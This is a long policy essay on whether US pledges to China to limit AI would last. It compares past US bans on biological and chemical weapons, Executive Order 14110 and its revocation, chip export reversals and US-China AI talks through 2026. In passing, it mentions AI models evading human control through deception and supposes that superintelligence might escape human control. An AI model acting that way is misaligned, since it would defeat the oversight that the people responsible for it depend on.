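Nixon's order, printed in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and limited the programme to research on defences such as immunisation. He extended the ban to toxins (poisons that living things produce) in February 1970. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

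The official reason for giving up biological weapons was that they were unpredictable. A commander could not be sure how far a disease would spread, or whether it would act in time to affect a battle. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it lost little deterrence by giving them up. Biological weapons were also cheap, so American research might help poorer countries acquire a weapon of mass destruction. Leitenberg's history suggests that this fear was sound, since virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969.

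*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme just as 25 years of effort had succeeded. That makes his decision a better precedent for AI than the abandonment of a failed project would be.

Nixon was more cautious about chemical weapons. In the same order, he kept them as a deterrent and promised only that the United States would not use them first. He excluded from that promise herbicides and riot-control agents, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. The United States thus renounced weapons it thought it could do without. If Washington offered China a pledge on AI, Chinese officials could learn a good deal from its exemptions.

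Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then settled the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States. The convention, which governments signed on 10 April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provides for no inspections. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon had said he hoped the Senate would affirm his decisions, but it took five years to do so. It consented to the convention by 90 votes to 0 on 16 December 1974, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117* (1974). Nixon had resigned four months earlier, and the United States had no biological weapons left.

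### The Soviet Union's secret programme

The Soviet Union violated the convention from the day it took effect in March 1975. Its leaders had approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Soviet military could not deliver them to the continental United States outside Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China.

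In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence under American pressure and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Russia also agreed that year to open its military biological sites to visitors, then let the talks on access fail. Three of those sites were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he could not tell whether weapons work continued inside them.

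The United States did not resume its own programme. It left the INF Treaty over a much smaller Russian violation, most likely because it had more to gain from doing so. The Pentagon wanted new intermediate-range missiles for Asia, whereas new biological weapons would have added little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads. Soviet cheating removed most of the value of mutual restraint (V in the first section), but the United States kept its promise because the gain from breaking it (T) was so small.

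Soviet officials may never have believed Nixon's promise. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American work on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of these messages only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the operation may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the operation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

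Even if he is right, the Soviet government had no inspectors who could confirm that the American renunciation was genuine. The Chinese government could likewise disbelieve an honest American pause in AI development, and an intelligence agency acting without the president's knowledge could add to its doubts.

### The verification protocol of 2001

From 1995 the convention's members tried to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and visits to biological facilities. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons. He said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. His government had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections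 physically possible would not produce reliable information. Visits might also expose trade secrets and American defences against biological attack. He added that the draft did not meet the known conditions for ratification, so he could not predict that the United States would ever join.

The talks might have failed even without American opposition, since some governments were demanding an end to export controls in return for their agreement. Mahley's technical argument also has some merit. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of plants that inspectors can recognise, whereas almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work. The American decision may therefore not reflect hostility to arms control, even though George W. Bush's administration gave notice less than five months later that it was leaving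 the ABM Treaty.

The largest AI training runs are closer to the chemical case, because they need big data centres that are difficult to hide. If developers learn to build equally capable systems with far less computing power, AI will become more like the biological case, and a future American government could reject inspections on Mahley's grounds. A rival would also find it hard to check claims about defensive research. Nixon's order allowed work on "offensive aspects" of germs where scientists needed it to plan protection, and a government could similarly claim that it had to build a dangerous AI system to learn how to defend against one.

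### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States began giving up chemical weapons before a treaty required it to. In November 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile, Tucker notes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. In May 1991 George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once a treaty took effect. Republican and Democratic administrations both contributed to that treaty. Reagan's began it, Bush's signed it in January 1993 and Bill Clinton's sent it to the Senate, as Clinton (1997) reminded senators in *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

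On 24 April 1997 the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans voted in favour, and the other 26 Republicans voted against, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. Only four Republicans supported the test-ban treaty two years later, under the same majority leader. Republican presidents had done much of the work on the chemical treaty, which must have helped, as did the several months that officials and senators spent drafting the resolution of consent. Clinton accepted all 28 of the resolution's conditions in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

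The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* describes those conditions. Supporters and opponents negotiated them together and dropped five others that would have prevented ratification. Several would matter to anyone drafting an AI treaty:

- Inspectors may not send samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad.
- If a site's owner refuses an inspection, the government must obtain a warrant.
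- The president must certify every year that the convention's limits on the most dangerous chemicals are not significantly harming legitimate American business.
- If another country's violation threatens American security and lasts more than a year, the president must consult the Senate about a vote on staying in.
- The Senate intends to approve militarily significant arms limits only as Article II treaties.

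If senators came to regard a cap on AI training as an arms limit, they could cite the last condition to argue against approving it by ordinary majorities. But the condition is a statement of intent, and a later Senate could ignore it.

Congress then passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* to carry out the convention. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly develops, produces, possesses or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for any number of years, and the penalty is death or life imprisonment if someone dies as a result. Officials may hold such weapons only until they are destroyed. The Act's definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on American membership of the convention, so a president who withdrew would probably need Congress to change the law before the government could make these weapons again.

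The same Act weakens the inspections. The president may refuse any inspection he thinks may threaten national security, as OpenJurist's *22 USC 6727* shows. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* objects to the restriction on samples too, because analysis at an outside laboratory may be crucial in deciding whether a country has cheated. Other members can copy both exceptions. If an AI treaty had these exceptions, China could turn inspectors away from a data centre and cite American practice.

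The United States declared nearly 30,000 metric tons of chemical weapons and had until April 2007 to destroy them. It finished sixteen years late, after several extensions. Koplow (2012), in *Train Wreck*, called the American record a violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, quotes a local campaigner who said the main difficulty was persuading the military to replace incineration with a method that nearby residents would accept. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition, a rocket filled with nerve agent, on 7 July 2023, and the treaty's inspectors, the OPCW (2023), verified its destruction.

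The work continued through four changes of party in the White House, and no president tried to keep the weapons. A rival could reasonably have trusted the United States to disarm, but not to do it on time. Delay mattered little here because the weapons were old and in storage, but it could matter a great deal in an AI agreement.

### Why the bans lasted, and whether AI is similar

Destroying the stocks made it harder to return to chemical weapons, because the government would have to build new plants with money from Congress, probably against the opposition of people living nearby. Destruction does less to explain why the United States has not returned to biological weapons, since the Soviet plans show that a country with the right factories can produce thousands of tons of germs within a year. Domestic law cannot be the main explanation either, because Nixon's renunciation had lasted five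 years before the Senate consented to a treaty, and Congress had turned against the chemical stockpile thirteen years before it passed the 1998 Act.

The stigma against these weapons and support in both parties for giving them up probably mattered more. Most people find the weapons repugnant, so a president who revived them would lose support at home and abroad. But their low military value made it easier for both parties to agree and for the stigma to last. The United States had nuclear weapons and did not need the others. Similarly, it has kept its moratorium on nuclear tests partly because it has little to learn from another test. No large industry depended on nerve agents or weaponised germs. American chemical companies could accept the Chemical Weapons Convention because the chemicals it restricts most tightly have few commercial uses.

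Frontier AI lacks this advantage. The companies that sell it would have reason to lobby every new Congress and president against a cap on training, and the armed forces also want better AI. If senators attached the condition on commercial harm to an AI treaty, no president could honestly certify each year that the cap was not significantly harming American business. It would also be hard to stigmatize a technology that many voters use at work.

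This comparison might change if the American government became convinced that superintelligence would escape human control. A system that obeys nobody is useless to the country that builds it, so the gain from breaking the promise (T) would be small or negative. Nixon's objection that biological weapons were unpredictable was a weaker version of this reasoning. The United States might then keep its promise even if it caught China cheating, because a second uncontrollable system would not protect it from the first. The United States would be more likely to respond with threats or sabotage than with its own training run.

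That belief would have to last through many presidencies, including those of presidents whose advisers said they had learned to control such systems. Governments can also disagree about the same danger. Soviet leaders knew as much as Nixon did about disease and nuclear deterrence, but they expanded their programme while he closed his.

The belief would also apply to only some of the systems a treaty would prohibit. Nobody knows exactly at what point control would fail, so negotiators would have to set the limit well below it. Some of the systems above the limit would be controllable and very profitable, and a president could want those while still fearing superintelligence.

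## The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in 2025

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the federal government's main order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The American bans on chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, have lasted through many changes of party in the White House. The order instructed American officials and contained no commitment to China, so Trump broke no international commitment by revoking it. But a president who agreed an AI limit with China might have to carry it out at home through another executive order.

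### What the order required

Most of the order's instructions concerned federal agencies, but Section 4.2 extended to private AI developers (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the commerce secretary to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

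A company had to report any training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy), and how it protected the weights from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had.

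Until officials set other criteria, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the cluster reports would have shown officials where companies could quickly carry out a very large training run.

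The order let companies train models of any size as long as they reported the work. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make sure that American industry can supply the national defence. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department explained that the Act allows the government to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony in order to study the defence industry. Arms manufacturers were starting to build AI into their products, so the department said it needed to know which models existed and whether they were safe. This power to collect information would be a weak basis for forbidding a company to train a model.

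An agreement that did set a ceiling would still need reports. Unless the American government knew which companies were training large models, it could not assure China that they were staying below the ceiling.

### One entry in a list of 78

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, in a single order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th in the text sent to Congress, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

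Congress had no part in the decision. Trump reported the revocation to Congress in a letter dated 17 March, eight weeks after the order had ended. He did so under the emergency-powers laws because Biden's order had amended an older emergency order on cyberattacks.

The revocation surprised few people because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised it. In 2015, 47 senators had similarly warned Iran that the next president could revoke the nuclear deal.

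Complying with the reporting duty would have taken companies very little work. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on reports. For 15 companies, that is roughly two months of one employee's time each. The gain from ending the duty (T in the first section) was therefore tiny. A low T has helped to preserve the moratorium on nuclear tests, but the reporting duty ended anyway because the new administration saw little value in the reports (V) and lost almost nothing by dropping them (C).

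The revocation is imperfect evidence of how a president would treat a promise to China. Revoking an order that carried out an agreement with China would also free China from its side, so a president might hesitate. Trump was discarding a long order with many parts that Republicans disliked, and he may have given the reporting section little thought. But AI companies would press a new president much harder to remove a ceiling on training than a quarterly reporting requirement. If the ceiling rested on an executive order, the president could remove it on his first day, even while a treaty with China remained formally in force.

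### What ended and what survived

The Commerce Department had begun to collect information before the revocation. It sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The department left biological models to a separate survey.

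The proposed rule defined "training" as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, including adjustments after the main run. An AI treaty would need a similarly broad definition to prevent a reinterpretation like the one Reagan's lawyers attempted with the ABM Treaty.

The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The proposal was still unfinished in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The department appears never to have issued a final version. Officials had taken more than ten months to propose the rule, which left too little time to complete it before the new president took office.

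Trump's revocation of the order left the Defense Production Act in force, since a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. A later president could therefore demand the same reports again without asking Congress. American reporting rules could then start and stop with each change of party, as American membership of the Paris Agreement has.

The government's testing of AI models continued under a new name. Biden's administration had created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements to test models from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce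 Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

The centre kept the two testing agreements announced under Biden but renegotiated them to fit Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added three more companies, whose models it will evaluate before release, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. This gave Trump's administration testing agreements with five major developers. The companies take part voluntarily, however, whereas Biden's order had made reporting safety test results compulsory.

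### Why a statute would have been harder to undo

If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, Trump could not have cancelled it by executive order. Both houses would have had to vote to repeal it, and the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Republicans held 53 seats in January 2025, so they would have needed at least seven Democratic votes or budget reconciliation, a procedure that excludes most purely regulatory changes. The 1998 law that makes chemical weapons a crime is protected in the same way.

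A president can still refuse to enforce a statute. On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The pause was for 75 days, and he later extended it several times. Members of both parties had voted for the law, and the Supreme Court had upheld it three days earlier. A rival therefore could not assume that an American company would obey a limit on AI just because Congress had made it law.

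An unenforced statute would still offer more protection than a revoked order, because it would remain law and a later president could resume enforcing it. A company planning to spend billions of dollars on an illegal training run would have to consider how the next administration might treat it.

### Chip controls that changed without an election

Regulations are harder to revoke than executive orders but easier to revoke than statutes. An agency issues them under powers granted by Congress, and normally has to publish a new regulation to remove an old one. Trump's treatment of a Biden rule on AI chips shows that this requirement can do little to protect a policy.

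The Commerce Department issued the "AI Diffusion Rule" on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into tiers. It capped the number of advanced chips most of the world could buy and barred their export to China and Russia, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It also restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the department would rescind the rule and had told its officers not to enforce it. A new regulation formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, so for 18 months it remained law but had no practical effect.

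Trump's administration also changed its own policy on chips several times.

| Date | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | It told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. Sales stopped. |
| July 2025 | It said that it would grant the licences. |
| December 2025 | Trump said that he would allow licensed sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip, with a 25 per cent share for the US government. |
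| February to March 2026 | The Commerce Department submitted a draft rule on worldwide chip sales for review, then withdrew it. |
| 16 November 2026 | The department tightened controls on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. |

It gave no reason for withdrawing the draft, according to Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026).

The regulation of November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a company based in China with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. The regulation also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already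 installed abroad can come under the regulation if a data centre starts using them for such a customer. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too.

According to a CNN report relayed in ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), officials disagreed about how far to go on overseas chip sales, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had challenged Lutnick in the Situation Room that month. The Commerce Department issued the regulation but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The regulation took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

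The United States changed its position on whether China could buy the H20 and H200 within months, under the same president, even though its broader goal arguably hardly changed. Washington has tried for years to keep China from getting the best American chips, and the November regulation closed a gap that renting had opened. Export policy also has to adapt as chips improve, but these decisions were about whether China could buy the products at all.

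These reversals would matter directly if the United States offered China chips in exchange for a limit on training. Commerce officials will review applications under the November regulation case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so a different official or a new dispute could stop the supply. That risk would give China another reason to bargain as Iran did in 2015.

### Voluntary review and the White House accord

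In 2026 Trump's administration partly returned to overseeing the most advanced models. In early May there were reports that it might require companies to get clearance before releasing these models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump put off signing an order that month, and the one he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, made companies' participation voluntary.

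Under the order, the government asks developers to let it examine new models for 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order stops short of licensing, and that the government could miss important models if major developers declined to take part. The order does not define which models it covers. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities, which the National Security Agency would use to decide which models are covered.

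A capability test cannot replace Biden's computing threshold in an agreement to limit training. A company can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before starting it, and inspectors can check the size of its data centre. But nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, and by then the company may already have built the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

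The administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. China could therefore reasonably believe that Washington can restrain an American AI company when it wants to, but China would still have to judge how long a president would want to do so.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method.

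The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the event but did not sign. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", but it sets no limit on the size or ability of a model. At the signing, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. A president who believes this would see an enormous gain in breaking a limit before China did.

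Still, Trump, who ended compulsory reporting in January 2025, was asking for early access to new models by June 2026. The new order's focus on hacking suggests that he acted because the danger had become more concrete. A later president might likewise restore an abandoned AI limit if the risks became hard to ignore. But more than sixteen months passed between Trump's two orders, and in a gap that long a company could build a data centre and train a system that the limit would have prohibited.

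## AI understandings between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

While American rules for AI companies came and went, the United States and China reached several understandings about AI between 2023 and 2026, some between just the two of them and some with other governments. All were political commitments, and none limited how large or capable an AI system could be. They still give a rival some evidence of how a new president treats a predecessor's promises on AI.

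### Declarations and talks under Biden

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories resolved to work together on the risks but did not say what each would do or how anyone would check. When ministers met again in Seoul six months later, the United States signed their statement and China did not.

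Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials would hold talks on AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two sides appear to have held no second round before Biden left office, so Donald Trump inherited no talks to end.

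Biden and Xi made a more specific promise in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the pledge. Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, so responsibility for keeping the American promise would pass to him when Biden left office nine weeks later. GZERO Media wrote that nobody yet knew how American policy on China would change, though people expected Trump's to be about as aggressive as Biden's.

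The Lima pledge required nothing new of the United States. The Pentagon had already said in a 2022 review that a human would stay in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in December 2024 Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence law as a statement of policy. Trump's government does not appear to have renounced the pledge. No president wants a computer to start a nuclear war without his approval, so the gain from breaking the pledge (T in the first section) is close to zero. However, the leaders did not define "human control", and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check for it.

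### A European convention and a refusal in Paris

In September 2024 the Biden administration signed the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states in which the United States is an observer. The convention, which China has not signed, requires its parties to ensure that uses of AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would hardly restrain the companies that train the largest models, because it exempts activities that protect national security and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies that are not working for the government.

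The United States appears never to have ratified the convention, so it has only the weak duty of a signatory, as it does under the test-ban treaty. Biden signed the convention with less than five months left in office, too late to take it through the Senate.

Trump's return changed the American position within weeks. At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, about 60 governments, including China's, signed a statement in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused, and Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain also refused, complaining that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little to address national security, so the American refusal was not in itself a sign of bad faith. The United States broke no promise in Paris, but it and China had reversed positions since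 the Seoul summit. A Chinese official could see that an election had taken the American government from leading this series of summits to refusing to sign the main statement.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nearly nine years, and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this four days after the visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agreement restored roughly what Biden and Xi had arranged in 2023. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) set two tests for the visit: whether the countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, and whether later meetings would confirm and extend it. One contributor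 to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more impressed, and counted the start of institution-building among the summit's profound but less noticed results.

Xi made a return visit to Washington in September. On the 25th, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

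The Chinese account of the White House talks was more general. Xinhua reported that Xi was willing to continue the dialogue, wanted to prevent the misuse of AI and thought that people must keep control of it. He also said that each country should use its own strengths instead of guarding against the other, which was probably a complaint about chip controls. The White House said that both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry, in an answer published by CCTV News, said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, and its spokesperson kept saying "artificial intelligence". This small disagreement showed that the White House might describe a Chinese concession more generously than Beijing would.

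An incident channel has a better chance of lasting than a limit on training, because a president gives up almost nothing by keeping it. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 outlasted the Soviet Union. But a channel helps only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

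In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He added that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was also reluctant to add guardrails that might endanger the American lead.

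### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that the two leaders had made a promise about military AI. He said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported both versions.

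Bessent's first wording would require a human to take part in every military decision made with AI. Some warships can already fire automatically at incoming missiles, so both navies might have to change how they defend themselves. His last wording would require a human only when a major operation began, and machines could choose thousands of targets after that. No government is likely to start a major operation without a person deciding to, so this version would change almost nothing. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a human in every decision, so the United States would need new rules to comply with the first wording.

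VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the pledge. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work.

Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains no military pledge. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for closer cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, and Beijing does not appear to have contradicted him. But a future Chinese government could correctly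 say that China's published account never mentioned military decisions.

Trump's comments were also vaguer than Bessent's. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi both thought some limits on SI would be good, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Back at the White House on 20 November, he said that SI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). "Going to" suggests that Trump thought the guardrails still had to be negotiated, while Bessent described at least one as settled.

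If the two leaders made their promise only orally, American officials apparently do not have to write it down for Congress. Democrats will chair the foreign affairs committees of both houses from January 2027 and could ask the State Department for the text, but there may not be one. A later president willing to honour the pledge might have to ask Bessent or the Chinese what it was.

Trump had told the APEC leaders on the day he met Xi that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). This is compatible with "joint guardrails" if he was rejecting rules made by international bodies and would accept a bargain between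 two presidents, which is how he has dealt with China throughout 2026. A cap on training is harder to reconcile with his promise to oppose "anything" that would control SI.

A bargain between two presidents also depends heavily on who they are. Trump told Xi at the start of their meeting that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has about two years left in office, and a Chinese planner might well ask what would happen afterwards. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which reported the remark, quoted the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing wanted to preserve its relationship with Trump because divisions within his administration were driving the latest restrictions. Xi is 73 and has named no successor, so the American side faces similar uncertainty.

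Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. A joint text there, even a nonbinding one, would make the Shenzhen pledge more useful, since Chinese and American officials could at least hold each other to the same words. In Lima, Biden and Xi had already published matching language on nuclear weapons.

### Chinese views of American reliability

Chinese officials more often complain in public that Washington acts against an understanding while the president who made it is still in office. They rarely say that the next president may abandon an agreement. On 2 June 2025, three weeks after the two countries announced a trade truce in Geneva, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seriously undermining it. The ministry cited new American guidance against using Chinese AI chips, a halt to sales of chip-design software and plans to cancel Chinese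 students' visas. Three days earlier, Trump had accused China of violating the truce.

Xi made a milder version of this complaint in Shenzhen. He told Trump that the key was to act on what they had agreed, and that their teams had to keep communicating. The Commerce Department had tightened American chip restrictions three days earlier, and the two cabinet members beside Trump, Bessent and Marco Rubio, ran departments that had helped draft them. In the Chinese account, then, Xi was asking for the rest of the American government to match Trump's goodwill, which it had not done.

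Scholars in China have been blunter. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the two leaders' friendliest of the year, but said that it would not alter the American choice to compete strategically with China and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions in this regard". A ShanghaiTech University strategy note of May 2026 described the trade truce of late 2025 as a fragile, tactical easing that had left deeper structural conflicts unresolved. On this view, American policy towards China would remain competitive whoever was president, and a friendly summit would mostly gain time.

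These writers work in a political system that discourages them from blaming Beijing, so they are likely to blame Washington. But their conclusion does not depend on the United States being unusually dishonest, and American officials say much the same about competition. When Bessent announced the military pledge on CNBC, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the United States intends to stay ahead, Chinese officials may reasonably suspect that it would accept a limit only while the limit preserved its lead.

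Beijing is willing to hold talks despite distrust. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent and quoted a Chinese saying that the future is bright but the road is winding. He called on both countries to make cooperation the main theme and manage their disagreements, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). If the Americans later lose interest, agreeing to talk and exchange warnings exposes China to much less risk than closing data centres would.

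A change of party in Congress could also make American policy towards China harsher, even under the same president. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling that, once the new Congress met, they would press the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on advanced chips.

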